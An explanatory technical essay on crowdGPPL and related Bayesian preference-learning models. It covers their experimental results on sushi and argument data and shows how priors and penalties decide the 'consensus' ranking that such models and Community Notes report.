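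The update for a scale shows how shrinkage works. The expected value of s is

(α₀ + M/2) / (β₀ + T/2),

where α₀ and β₀ are the settings of the gamma prior and T measures the size of the component's values at the M inducing points, including their uncertainty. When a component explains little, its values are small, T falls and s rises. A larger s tightens the prior around zero, which makes the values smaller in the next round. The formula also limits the process, because the implied prior variance can't go below β₀ / (α₀ + M/2). Simpson and Gurevych set α₀ to 1 and β₀ to 100 in their simulations. With those settings the floor is about 2 for 100 inducing points and about 0.2 for 1,000, so how fully a spare component disappears depends partly on choices made before seeing any data.

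### Why an update costs the same on a larger dataset

The updates all increase a single quantity, a lower bound on the log probability of the observed answers. The answers enter this bound as a sum with one term per comparison, so a random sample of the terms, scaled up, estimates the whole sum. In *stochastic variational inference*, each update draws a batch of comparisons, perhaps 1,000 out of a million, and counts each one 1,000 times. At update i, the algorithm moves a fraction (i + ε)^(−r) of the way from its old estimate to the one computed from the batch. With ε = 1 and r = 0.9, the first batch gets a weight of 0.54 and the hundredth a weight of 0.016, so early estimates soon lose their influence and later batches make only small changes.

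For B comparisons in a batch, the time for the items' share of an update grows in proportion to

C · (M³ + M²B + MB²),

and the users' share has the same form. The modeller chooses C, M and B in advance. The numbers of items, users and comparisons in the dataset don't appear, and the memory an update needs doesn't depend on them either. The scales can also settle early, before the algorithm has gone through all the data, and several computers can process different batches at once.

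The total time can still grow, since one pass through ten times as many comparisons takes ten times as many batches. A more varied collection of items may also need more inducing points. Keeping the time per batch fixed also depends on having useful user features. If users' weights are independent in the prior, an inducing point for Alice carries no information about Bob, so the model needs one for each person whose tastes it must learn.

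Khan, Ko and Seeger (2014), in *Scalable Collaborative Bayesian Preference Learning*, argue that factorising the posterior loses considerable accuracy, particularly when data are scarce, and works poorly for Gaussian processes. A factorised posterior also can't represent the dependence between the consensus and individual tastes, which matters here. If item 1 beats item 2 in a few answers, the cause may be the consensus or the tastes of the people who answered, and the more the model attributes to one, the less it attributes to the other. Simpson and Gurevych accept the approximation so that their method scales, and point out that *expectation propagation*, the more accurate alternative that Khan and colleagues use, isn't guaranteed to converge.

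### Predictions for unseen items and people

The expected utility of an item for a user is the expected consensus plus, for each component, the expected item factor times the expected weight. To predict a choice between a and b, the model also needs the variance of the utility difference:

Var(t(a) − t(b)) + Σ [ω_c · (v̂_c(a) − v̂_c(b))² + (ŵ_c² + ω_c) · Var(v_c(a) − v_c(b))].

Here v̂ and ŵ are expected values and ω is the variance of the user's weight. The predicted probability is Φ(expected difference / √(1 + variance)). In the table above, only the new user's weight was uncertain. With ω = 1 and positions 2 apart, the variance was 2² × 1 = 4.

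Suppose nobody has compared a fourth item, whose features give it a correlation of 0.9 with item 1 and none with the others. If all prior variances are 1, its expected consensus utility is 0.45 and its expected position on the component is 0.9, each with variance 0.19. If Alice's weight is known exactly, the model predicts a 94% chance that she will pick the new item over item 2, compared with 97% for item 1.

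The model handles new people the same way. If Dan's features give him a correlation of 0.6 with Alice and none with Bob, his expected weight is 0.48 with variance 0.64, and the model gives him a 75% chance of picking item 1 over item 2. The model infers this from resemblance alone, and Dan's first few answers may well contradict it. If his features resemble nobody's, his expected weight is zero and he gets the consensus ranking. For two items unlike any in the data, the prediction is close to 50%.

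### Earlier models and what they leave out

This structure predates crowdGPPL. *Collaborative Learning of Preference Rankings* (Salimans, Paquet and Graepel, 2012) fits a model to comparisons that gives each user a few weights and each item a few factors. Each item also has a bias shared by all users, which corresponds to t and accounts for some items being more popular than others. The priors are independent normal distributions that use no features, so the model can't make a specific prediction about a new item until someone ranks it.

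Salimans and colleagues tested this model on a survey in which 5,000 people each ranked two lists of ten types of sushi, drawn from 100 types. They trained on one list and predicted the order of the other. The predicted and actual orders had an average rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 means identical orders, compared with 0.49 for an older method.

The two models also handle noise differently. Salimans and colleagues draw one random error for each user and item and keep it for all of that user's comparisons. Under their model, someone who picks a over b and b over c must also pick a over c, and a user can have a lasting liking for an item that the components don't explain. CrowdGPPL draws new errors for every comparison, so it can accommodate people who contradict themselves, but it has no term for such lasting likings.

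Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, brought in the features. Their 2012 model gives user j a preference for a over b of

g_j(a, b) = Σ w_c(j) · h_c(a, b),

where each h_c is a function of a pair of items that all users share. Both the weights and the shared functions have Gaussian process priors. The kernel for pairs ensures that swapping the two items reverses the sign of h, so the predicted probabilities for a over b and b over a always sum to 1.

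The model has no consensus term. If a user has no features, the expected weights are zero and the model predicts 50% for every pair, even when everyone else agrees. In the example above, where both Alice and Bob prefer item 1 to item 3, crowdGPPL predicts an 80% chance that a new user will too. User features can partly fill this gap, since a newcomer who resembles existing users inherits some of their weights. The model outputs preferences between pairs rather than utilities for items, so producing a ranking is less direct. Its computational requirements also grow in proportion to the number of users and the number of distinct pairs, even after Houlsby and colleagues reduce them with an approximation similar to inducing points.

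Their paper also gives a method for choosing questions that would suit any model of this kind. It selects pairs on which plausible versions of the user would answer confidently but differently. Items 1 and 2 are such a pair for the new user, because the 55% prediction averages over people like Alice and people like Bob. The prediction for two nearly identical items would also be near 50%, but her answer would reveal nothing about her tastes.

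Other approaches share information between people without using components. Houlsby and colleagues compared their model with a hierarchical one, in which each user has a full utility function and all these functions share a prior. The hierarchical model allows any kind of taste but requires a separate Gaussian process for each user. Mixed-effects HodgeRank, by Qianqian Xu and co-authors, also adds individual deviations to a common utility. It assumes that most annotators follow the common utility and a small number depart from it strongly, so it estimates a sparse set of deviations. This suits a crowd with a few outliers better than one in which everyone leans somewhat in one of several directions.

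Khan and colleagues combine components with private tastes. Their utility for item a and user j is

μ(a) + Σ v_c(a) · w_c(j) + s_j(a),

where μ(a) is an item bias shared by everybody and s_j is a separate Gaussian process for each user, with item features as its input. The last term can represent a taste that one person has and nobody else shares, provided that it follows the features. CrowdGPPL has no such term. In exchange, it makes the components themselves depend on item and user features, and it estimates a distribution for every factor and weight. Simpson and Gurevych describe the older method as optimising the users' weights, but Khan and colleagues average over the weights and optimise the item factors.

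The private term helped only when there were enough items to distinguish. Khan and colleagues measured error with a loss that is 0 for confident correct predictions and 1 for coin flips. When 200 people each made three comparisons among ten types of sushi, adding the private term to the components lowered the loss only from 0.856 to 0.854, with both versions using the same approximation. With 5,000 people, ten comparisons each, 100 types and ten components, it lowered the loss from 0.730 to 0.690. These sushi runs left out the item bias μ, so they don't measure what a consensus term contributes.

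Khan and colleagues also found that the loss depends on the rank, which is the number of components. On a set of film ratings converted to comparisons, the loss fell from 0.589 with 5 components to 0.485 with 30, then rose slightly to 0.490 with 50 as the model began to fit noise. They fixed the number at 30 after looking at such results, whereas crowdGPPL uses its learned scales to turn off the components it doesn't need.

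## What modelling both levels gained on sushi and arguments

Simpson and Gurevych tested crowdGPPL on simulated data, people's sushi rankings and crowd workers' judgements of online arguments. They compared it mainly with two simpler approaches, a pooled model and a separate Gaussian process for each person. If crowdGPPL does better than the pooled model, that suggests the individual terms are useful. Doing better than the separate models suggests that one person's answers help to predict another's.

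They report three measures. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gave the chosen item the higher probability. *Cross-entropy error* also takes the model's confidence into account. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, averaged over all comparisons, and lower is better. A prediction of 80% scores 0.22 if right and 1.61 if wrong, while always predicting 50% scores 0.69. *Kendall's τ* compares a predicted ranking with a reference ranking. It is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on 75% of pairs.

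### Simulated crowds

Simpson and Gurevych simulated data from crowdGPPL, so they knew the true consensus. They drew utilities using a consensus, five components and 20 users (their summary of the data lists 25), and repeated the experiment 25 times with new data. CrowdGPPL recovered the consensus ranking better than either simpler approach, even as they increased the noise. Users who consistently departed from the consensus distorted the pooled model. The researchers averaged all the users' predicted utilities from the separate models, but those models didn't benefit from sharing information during training. CrowdGPPL did better on individual users' rankings only when the noise was below 0.3 on the researchers' scale.

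They also checked whether the model recovers the true components. The data had 1, 3, 10 or 20 of these, and the model always had 20 available. They matched true components to inferred ones, starting with the most highly correlated pair. The matches were reasonably good with more than about 500 comparisons and improved little beyond 700. They were best with 20 true components, possibly because the model then had the right number. This procedure somewhat overstates how well the model does, since the best of 20 candidates will correlate with a true component partly by chance.

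The data came from crowdGPPL's own equations, so these results show that the fitting method works when the model is correct, but not whether real people's tastes have this form.

### Sushi

The sushi data come from Toshihiro Kamishima's surveys of 5,000 people. PrefLib, an online library of preference data, describes them in *Sushi Data (00014)* (2014). In one survey, everyone ranked the same ten types of sushi, and in another, each person ranked ten types out of a hundred. Simpson and Gurevych turned the rankings into pairwise comparisons, then trained models on some of each person's pairs and used them to predict others. The data have no reference consensus, so Simpson and Gurevych tested only predictions of personal preferences.

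They also included two older models that share information between people. CollabGP, by Houlsby and colleagues, has components but no consensus term. GPVU, by Khan and colleagues, adds a private utility function for each user. The table shows average accuracy over 25 repeats, with a standard deviation of at most two percentage points between repeats.

| Model | 100 people, 5 pairs each, 10 types | 100 people, 20 pairs each, 10 types | 5,000 people, 10 pairs each, 100 types |
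|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| One model per person | 67% | 83% | 75% |
| GPVU | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| CollabGP | 69% | 83% | 76% |
| CrowdGPPL | 71% | 84% | 76% |

The pooled model stayed at 65% however many answers each person gave, because it must make the same prediction for everyone. CrowdGPPL's lead over separate models was four points with five pairs per person, but only one point in the other two experiments, so sharing information between people helped most when each person had given very few answers. With more answers, nearly all of the gain over pooling came from modelling people individually rather than from sharing information between them. On the largest set, the separate models produced better rankings than crowdGPPL, with a τ of 0.60 against 0.54.

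Comparisons taken from a ranking never contradict each other, so they are easier to predict than answers given one at a time. Someone who ranks tuna above egg and egg above squid must also rank tuna above squid. Ten types of sushi form 45 pairs, and a model trained on 20 of one person's comparisons can predict many of the rest without data from anyone else. This probably helps explain why separate models did so well.

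The τ figures also appear to include the training pairs, since they compare rankings of all ten types. With five training pairs, crowdGPPL's τ was 0.48, which means it put 74% of pairs in the right order. We would expect this if it got all five training pairs and 71% of the rest right.

CollabGP came within two points of crowdGPPL in every experiment. It outputs no utilities, so τ cannot be computed for it. GPVU gained only two points when the number of answers per person rose from 5 to 20, while the other individual models gained at least 13. Simpson and Gurevych suggest that GPVU's maximum-likelihood steps may explain the small gain. If so, its low scores are due more to how it was fitted than to its private utility functions.

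For the 5,000 people, crowdGPPL, collabGP and the separate models each took about 30 minutes on a 12-core server, while the pooled model took one minute. Using inducing points in place of the ten types and 100 people did not visibly lower crowdGPPL's scores, since a version without that approximation scored 70% and 84% on the two smaller sets.

### Age, region and gender

The sushi data also include people's age group, gender, region and similar details, which become 123 features when each category gets its own column. Simpson and Gurevych didn't expect these details alone to predict personal tastes, so they linked only 10 of crowdGPPL's 20 components to the features and left everyone's weights on the other 10 independent.

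Even so, the features tended to lower accuracy. Removing them raised it from 84% to 85% with 20 pairs per person and from 76% to 78% on the largest set, where τ also rose from 0.54 to 0.57. With only five pairs per person, removing them lowered accuracy from 71% to 70%, so the features may help slightly when there is little other data. Removing them from collabGP raised its accuracy by one percentage point in the 20-pair experiment and made no difference in the others.

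A likely reason is that the prior pulls each person's weights towards those of others of the same age and region, which doesn't help if their tastes differ. Demographic features can help most with newcomers who haven't answered anything, but the experiments didn't include this case because every person had at least five training pairs.

The 18 features describing the sushi also mattered little. Removing them along with the user features left accuracy at 71%, 85% and 77%. Every type of sushi could appear in the training comparisons, so the model rarely had to predict preferences for an unfamiliar item from its description.

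### Arguments

Arguments are a harder test because the model must predict preferences between texts that nobody in its training data has compared. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, collected 1,052 short comments from two debating websites, on 16 questions such as whether schools should require physical education. They treated the two sides of each question as separate topics, 32 in all, and paired comments only within a topic. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each of 16,927 pairs. Each worker chose the more convincing argument or called the two equally convincing, and had to write a short reason.

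In *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, Simpson and Gurevych (2018) made a noisier version of the data by keeping only one of the five answers for each pair. Their crowdGPPL experiments used this version, which has 1,442 workers and an average of about 11 training comparisons per worker. They trained on 31 topics, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 32. For personal predictions, the model had to predict a worker's answers on a new topic from that worker's answers on other topics.

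Habernal and Gurevych built the reference consensus by combining all five answers with MACE, an algorithm that estimates each worker's reliability and the most likely correct answer. They dropped the 5% of pairs with the least certain MACE estimates, as well as ties and pairs that created a cycle, such as a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. This left 11,650 pairs for measuring accuracy. To get a reference ranking, they kept the ties and applied PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, to the network of comparisons.

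The "gold-standard" consensus is therefore roughly a majority vote weighted by reliability, with the most contested pairs left out. It differs from the shared utility t that crowdGPPL estimates, which could be checked directly in the simulations. MACE also treats disagreement as error, an assumption that crowdGPPL drops.

To test that assumption, Simpson and Gurevych added CrowdBT to the comparison. CrowdBT can't score new arguments, so they used it to estimate scores for the training arguments, then fitted a Gaussian process to those scores.

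| Model | Consensus accuracy | Consensus error | Consensus τ | Personal accuracy | Personal error | Personal τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 77% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 71% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| CrowdBT and Gaussian process | 75% | 0.53 | 0.45 | 69% | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| CrowdGPPL | 79% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 72% | 0.58 | 0.33 |

CrowdGPPL had the best accuracy and τ on both tasks, and its advantage in τ was significant at the 5% level. But its gains over the pooled model were small. The published figures are rounded, so the one-point gain in personal accuracy could be anything from almost zero to almost two points. CrowdGPPL's cross-entropy error was slightly worse than the pooled model's on both tasks, so the individual terms helped it pick the preferred argument more often but did not improve its probabilities. It may have been too confident in some of its mistakes.

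The results also depend on the starting points for the inducing-point clusters. In Simpson and Gurevych's 2018 experiments, varying them gave the pooled model's accuracy on a single topic a standard deviation of three points. If that is typical, this variation alone makes the average over 32 topics uncertain by about half a point, which is small compared with the gain in consensus accuracy but not with the gain in personal accuracy. The pooled model's τ on these data was 0.40 in the 2018 paper and 0.50 in the later one, which used a different rule for the length-scales. Changes to the set-up may therefore affect τ more than the individual terms do.

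The two-point gain in consensus accuracy is still useful. The pooled model was already a strong baseline, since in 2018 it beat a support vector machine (70%) and a neural network (73%) on the same data. Trained on the cleaned labels, it reached 79%. CrowdGPPL got the same accuracy from one unfiltered answer per pair, without paying five workers to judge each pair. CrowdBT's lower score suggests that estimating workers' reliability isn't enough, although fitting the model in two steps may also have lowered the score.

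How the data were collected probably limited what the individual terms could add. Habernal and Gurevych told workers to be objective, not to judge whether a claim was true and not to express their own position. They rejected work in which people gave their opinions and avoided pairing arguments from opposite sides because workers' beliefs might bias the comparison. About two-thirds of workers reported no standpoint on the topic.

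Simpson and Gurevych had expected workers' views on a subject to affect which arguments convinced them. The model could learn about a worker's views if that worker had also judged arguments on the opposite side of the same debate. Otherwise, it could learn only general tastes, such as a liking for statistics or a dislike of bad spelling.

### What the consensus and the components each contributed

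Comparing crowdGPPL with versions that lack one of its two parts shows how much each part contributes. The pooled model is close to a version with no components, although the researchers chose its prior settings separately. The table gives accuracy on personal preferences. All the figures are for models without user features, which the argument data didn't have.

| Data | Shared utility only | Components only | Both |
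|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, 5 pairs each | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| Sushi, 20 pairs each | 65% | 84% | 85% |
| Sushi, 5,000 people | 65% | 76% | 78% |
| Arguments, all workers | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Arguments, workers with over 50 training pairs | 72% | 74% | 74% |

On sushi, crowdGPPL's performance came mostly from the components. Adding a consensus gained one or two points, but on the largest set τ was slightly lower with it, at 0.57 against 0.58. CollabGP, which also lacks a consensus, provides a rough check on this result. Without user features it scored 69%, 84% and 76%, almost the same as crowdGPPL with its consensus removed.

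The shared utility mattered more on arguments. Without it, personal accuracy fell from 72% to 68%, below the pooled model's 71%, and τ fell from 0.33 to 0.23. Simpson and Gurevych think this is because many workers gave few answers, so the consensus helped by identifying arguments that most people find very poor or very convincing. The pooled model also has a shared utility, so the evidence that individual terms help is the much smaller rise in accuracy from 71% with that model to 72% with both levels.

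Judging by the learned scales, the data also supported few components. The model had 20 available for sushi and 50 for arguments, but in both cases many had a small variance and contributed little to the predictions.

For workers with more than 50 training pairs, removing the consensus didn't change accuracy, and the components raised it two points above the pooled model's. Shrinkage should produce this pattern, since a person's own answers count for more as they accumulate. Yet crowdGPPL's τ was lower for these workers than for all workers (0.27 against 0.33). The pooled model's τ was also lower (0.25 against 0.31), while the version without a consensus had a higher τ (0.27 against 0.23).

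Simpson and Gurevych suggest that people willing to do more of the task may differ more from the consensus, in ways the model doesn't fully capture. The rise in the version without a consensus fits this explanation, but the higher accuracy for the same workers is harder to reconcile with it. No worker ranked the arguments directly, so any personal reference ranking has to come from the pairs that worker judged. This makes τ less reliable here than on sushi.

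## What "consensus" means when the data leave it open

CrowdGPPL splits each person's utilities into a consensus and an individual deviation, but the comparisons don't determine how much belongs to each. Two versions of the model can make identical predictions for every user and every pair of items, yet produce different consensus rankings.

### Moving utility between the consensus and the users

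To get from one version to another, add a constant k_c to every user's weight on component c, and subtract the matching combination of item factors from the consensus:

w′_c(j) = w_c(j) + k_c and t′(a) = t(a) − Σ k_c · v_c(a).

User j's utility for item a is then

t(a) − Σ k_c · v_c(a) + Σ v_c(a) · (w_c(j) + k_c) = t(a) + Σ v_c(a) · w_c(j),

which is the utility we started with. This works for any constants, so the consensus is not identifiable. More comparisons don't help, because both versions predict all of them equally well.

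In the earlier example with Alice and Bob, item 1 had a consensus utility of 0.5 and item 2 had 0.2. If we add 0.2 to both people's weights, the consensus utilities become 0.3 and 0.4, so item 2 now ranks first in the consensus. Alice's utilities for the two items are still 1.3 and −0.6, and Bob's are still −0.4 and 1.1.

The consensus is the utility function of a person whose weight is zero on every component. Adding constants to the weights changes what kind of person that is, so choosing a consensus means choosing a reference person. *Low-Rank Estimation of Nonlinear Panel Data Models* (2025) similarly treats additive terms in economic models as components with one side fixed at 1. Because t works like such a component, we can mix some of it into the others without changing any prediction.

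Some conclusions hold for any sensible reference person. Utility is linear in the weights, so if every user prefers a to b, anyone whose weights are a mixture of users' weights does too. Alice and Bob both prefer item 1 to item 3, so every reference person between them does as well. They disagree about items 1 and 2, so a reference person between them could prefer either one.

### Two blocs and two exact fits

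Suppose 70 users value item X at 1 and 30 value it at −1, while all 100 value item Y at 0.3. One component can represent this exactly, with X at position 1 and Y at position 0. The table gives two ways to do it.

| Weight of the 70 | Weight of the 30 | t(X) | t(Y) | Consensus leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.3 | Y |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | X |

With weights of 1 and −1, the reference person is halfway between the blocs, regardless of how many people each bloc has. The blocs' opposite reactions to X cancel, so t contains only the utility that both blocs share. Weights of 0.6 and −1.4 average zero over the 100 users, so t is their average utility.

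Whether t can be read as an average therefore depends on a convention. *Lasso ANOVA Decompositions for Matrix and Tensor Data* (2017) points out that additive terms fitted without the usual zero-sum constraints can't be read as population averages, and recommends decomposing the fitted table again to recover those averages. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues write out this step for a simplified model of Community Notes, the system of user-written notes on the platform X. That model has the same structure, with a *note intercept* in the role of t and an extra term for each rater's leniency. They subtract the mean weight from each rater's weight, then add the mean weight times the note's centred position to the note's intercept. Apart from an overall constant, the new intercept is the average of the fitted ratings over all raters. For the two blocs, whose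 weights of 1 and −1 average 0.4 across raters, centring raises t(X) from 0 to 0.4.

Alimohammadi and colleagues also prove that the centred intercepts converge to their true values as the numbers of raters and notes grow. The proof assumes that every rating is equally likely to be missing and that the penalties are small enough for their effect to vanish as the data grow. Under these assumptions, data can determine the average once we've decided to measure it.

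### How a penalty picks the consensus

When nobody makes that decision, the prior or penalty determines the outcome. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) note in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that a penalty on squared values is equivalent to a normal prior with mean zero, and that it selects one solution from the many that fit equally well.

For the two blocs, let the penalty be λ_t times the sum of the squared consensus utilities, plus 0.03 times the sum of the squared item factors and user weights. Doubling X's position v and halving every user weight w doesn't change any prediction, so we should first choose the scale that minimizes the penalty for each split. If the squared weights sum to S when v = 1, then v² + S/v² has a minimum of 2√S.

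- Weights of 1 and −1 give S = 100. The total penalty is 0.03 × 20 + 0.09λ_t, or 0.600 + 0.09λ_t.
- Weights of 0.6 and −1.4 give S = 84. The total penalty is 0.03 × 18.33 + 0.25λ_t, or 0.550 + 0.25λ_t.

The two are equal at λ_t = 0.313. Below that value the penalty favours the average, which puts X ahead, and above it the midpoint, which puts Y ahead. If we also allow every split in between, t(X) falls gradually as λ_t rises, and X drops behind Y at λ_t = 0.108.

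That threshold also depends on the size of the crowd. With 700 users against 300 instead of 70 against 30, it rises to 0.343, because there are ten times as many weights to penalise but still only one consensus utility per item. Having more contested items lowers it. A heavy penalty on intercepts therefore pushes the consensus value of contested items towards zero by an amount that depends on the dataset. Community Notes has such a penalty, which is five times its factor penalty according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026).

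A heavy enough penalty can override a unanimous preference. Suppose the 30 users valued X at 0.5 instead of −1, so that all 100 users prefer X to Y. Among the splits that fit exactly, a λ_t above about 0.92 still selects one with Y ahead of X. The reference person is then less keen on X than any real user. In practice, a penalty this large would probably also make the model fit the data less closely.

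These calculations assume that zero is meaningful, as it can be with ratings. Comparisons provide only each user's gap between X and Y, which is 0.7 for the 70 users and −1.3 for the other 30. The average gap is 0.1, and a penalty on t pulls the consensus gap from 0.1 towards zero. These penalties can make X's lead tiny, but they never put Y ahead. The split with Y ahead by 0.3 still predicts every comparison equally well, but the penalties don't select it.

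In crowdGPPL, adding user features can reverse the consensus without changing anyone's predicted choices. Users with identical features share their weights, so if the features separate the 70 from the 30 exactly, the prior penalises two weights instead of 100, and the penalty is smallest when the centre is halfway between the blocs. The most probable consensus then has Y ahead by up to 0.3, whereas X is ahead if the prior treats all 100 users as independent. The sushi experiments compared versions with and without features, but they tested only personal predictions and so couldn't have detected this reversal.

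Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fit a model of this kind to comparisons of language-model responses. Each user has a reward direction, which is a list of weights on numerical features of the responses. It is the sum of a shared direction and an individual departure. The penalty coefficients are 0.01 on the squared length of the shared direction and 10 on the average squared length of the departures. For any given set of user directions, the total penalty is smallest when the shared direction is their average multiplied by 10 / (10 + 0.01), or 0.999, so the shared direction is almost exactly the average over users. If we swapped the two coefficients and held the users' directions fixed, the shared direction would shrink to 0.001 times the average, and every prediction would stay the same.

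### Average, majority, bridging and unanimity

People use the word "consensus" for several different rules, which can rank the same two items differently. For the original two blocs they give:

| Meaning of consensus | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.4 | 0.3 | X |
| Majority | 70 prefer it | 30 prefer it | X |
| Bridging, midpoint of the blocs | 0 | 0.3 | Y |
| Bridging, less favourable bloc | −1 | 0.3 | Y |
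| Unanimous preference | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | Neither |

The average and the majority give the same result here, but they can differ. If the 70 valued X at 0.5 instead of 1, X's average would fall to 0.05, below Y's, although 70 people would still prefer X. The two versions of bridging can also give different results. An item worth 1 to one bloc and −0.2 to the other has a higher midpoint than Y (0.4 compared with 0.3), but scores lower than Y in the less favourable bloc.

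The appropriate rule depends on the purpose. Between April and July 2024, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders to find statements that both sides could support (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025). They expected unequal numbers from each side but wanted each to have equitable influence. Averaging over participants would have been a poor choice because it would have given the larger side more influence.

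They selected candidate statements in two ways. One was *max-min agreement*, which scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. This requires someone to define the groups, and when there are many, a low prediction for just one can exclude a statement that has support on both sides of the main divide. They therefore also fitted the Community Notes model, which learns the main divide from the votes, and chose statements with a high intercept and a position near zero. A language model condensed the statements from both lists into a set of collective statements, and participants voted on these directly. At least 84% of the participants on every side supported each final statement. This vote is better evidence of common ground than either score, because many of the votes used to compute the scores were predictions.

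Konya and colleagues describe the intercept both as the voting population's overall likelihood to agree and as a side-independent measure of agreement. These differ for the two blocs, since the population's average for X is 0.4, while the value that gives both sides equal influence is 0.

Unanimity is the least controversial standard, but it leaves most contested pairs unranked. If the data contain only comparisons, unanimity can show that everyone prefers one item to another, but not that anyone approves of either.

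### Why single components have no fixed meaning

The components have a similar problem. Suppose a film's positions on two components, violence and subtitles, are 1 and 0.5, and a viewer's weights are 0.6 and −0.4. The two components contribute 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the viewer's utility. If we replace them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and convert the weights the same way, the film's positions become 1.06 and 0.35, and the viewer's weights become 0.14 and 0.71. The contribution is still 0.4, but neither component now measures violence or subtitles alone.

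More generally, replacing V with RᵀV and W with R⁻¹W, for any invertible C × C matrix R, leaves the product VᵀW unchanged. Equal penalties on squared values rule out most stretching but not rotation, because rotating a set of coordinates preserves its sum of squares. The sign is also arbitrary, because reversing both raters' and notes' positions on Community Notes' axis leaves their products unchanged. Goyal and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the axis's positive and negative ends as named political camps.

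CrowdGPPL learns a separate scale for each component, so its prior can favour some axes over others when their scales differ. The scales reflect how much variation each axis accounts for, not whether the axis means anything to a person. Axes with equal scales remain interchangeable. This ambiguity affects Simpson and Gurevych's simulation, which matched each true component to an inferred one by correlation. If two equally important, unrelated components were rotated by 45 degrees, each inferred version would correlate with a true one at only about 0.71, even though every prediction would be perfect.

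A modeller who wants to describe the axes can fix them by convention. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which fits two components to Community Notes data from June 2026, orders them so that the first always accounts for the most disagreement among the notes, which makes separate runs comparable. Eldagla and colleagues show that changing the basis can give a single component any desired similarity to a concept such as helpfulness without changing any prediction. They mainly report the shared direction and each user's complete direction, which don't depend on the basis. When they need separate axes, they take the main directions in which users' centred departures vary and apply a standard rotation that makes them easier to interpret.

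The difference between two users' utilities for an item is also safe to interpret within a fitted model. It equals Σ v_c(a) · (w_c(j) − w_c(l)), which stays the same under a shift or a change of basis. When the data are comparisons, the level of each user's utilities is still arbitrary, so we can interpret only how this difference varies between items.

### Consistent choices and strong feelings

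Using the average as the reference person still requires choosing a unit to average in. Because crowdGPPL holds the noise constant, a person who chooses more consistently, for whatever reason, gets larger fitted utilities and counts for more in the average.

Suppose 60 people prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X, all equally strongly. The 60 answer in a hurry and choose X 69% of the time, while the 40 answer carefully and choose Y 98% of the time. The fitted gaps are about 0.5 for the 60 and −2 for the 40. Their average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.5, so Y wins, but only because the 40 answered more carefully. The same answers would appear if everybody were equally careful and the 40 cared four times as much, in which case Y's win would be correct.

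Differences in consistency can also look like differences in taste. Suppose one user ranks everything exactly as the consensus does, but with gaps twice as large. CrowdGPPL gives the consensus t a weight of 1 for every user, so it can represent this person only with a component that copies t. Goyal and colleagues instead give each rater a multiplier on the consensus. Doubling every multiplier and halving the consensus leaves their product unchanged, so they need another convention, which is to pull the multipliers towards 1.

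*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) gives an example in which tripling the intensity of one group's preferences changes which of two alternatives has the higher average utility, even though everyone's choices stay the same. The paper therefore leaves the choice of utility scale to the planner or analyst.

Other evidence about strength may help. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as response times and agreement between annotators to rank comparisons by how strong the preference seems to be. The paper describes strength as hard to measure reliably, and its method relies only on relative differences in the signals. This could help distinguish Alice's strong preferences from her weak ones, but it doesn't by itself show how Alice's strongest preference compares with Bob's.

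Comparing utilities between people requires a common unit. In 1957, Luce and Raiffa described the difficulty as the lack of an "outside thing" that both people can measure. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) works out when such a thing exists. If everyone's utility rises by exactly t when they receive t more units of some good, that good provides a common scale. The theory extends this to abstract changes that behave the same way. Caradonna and Raines claim that a planner would be justified in treating the resulting numbers as comparable, not that the numbers measure what people feel. Often several units qualify, and the ranking produced by adding up utilities generally depends on which unit is used.

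One of the rules they discuss, *relative utilitarianism*, rescales each person's utilities to the same range. X would then win in the example with 60 hurried and 40 careful people. With only two items, though, this rescaling turns the average into a majority vote, which ignores any real difference in how strongly people prefer one item to the other.

### Is a declared prior good enough?

A defender of these models can reply, rightly it seems, that every way of combining preferences needs a rule, and that a prior is as legitimate as any other if the modeller declares it. According to Caradonna and Raines, economists broadly agree that comparing utilities between people requires normative judgements from outside the data. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* favours explicit weights for each group over claims to maximise average utility, because the weights have a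 clear interpretation even when nobody knows how strongly each group feels. A declared prior can make the rule for combining preferences just as explicit.

There is also a practical argument for priors that put the average user at zero. CrowdGPPL gives a newcomer without informative features an expected weight of zero, so it predicts that the newcomer will have the reference person's preferences. If newcomers resemble existing users, the average is a sensible prediction, but that doesn't make it a fair way to choose what everybody sees. The modeller could also give newcomers the average weight and use a different reference person for the consensus.

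The declaration has to state the rule's effect, since most readers can't tell from "normal priors with mean zero" whether a bloc of 70 counts for more than a bloc of 30. Modellers also usually choose priors for reasons other than this effect. In the argument experiments, Simpson and Gurevych chose the settings for the scales of t, v and w by comparing accuracy on the training set. Accuracy is a good guide to how strongly a model should shrink its estimates, but it is no help in choosing between two consensuses that predict the same choices. Their successful simulations don't settle that choice either, because they generated the data with a known consensus from the same kind of prior that they used to recover it.

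A clearer approach is to choose the prior by how well it predicts, compute every user's utilities, and then apply a named rule, such as the average over users or the utility in the bloc that likes the item less. The modeller can apply several rules to the same fit and report which pairs of items change order between rules. In the two-bloc case, X leads under the average and the majority, while Y leads under both forms of bridging, so anyone who publishes a single winner has to defend the choice of rule.

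## Community Notes: a consensus score that decides what is published

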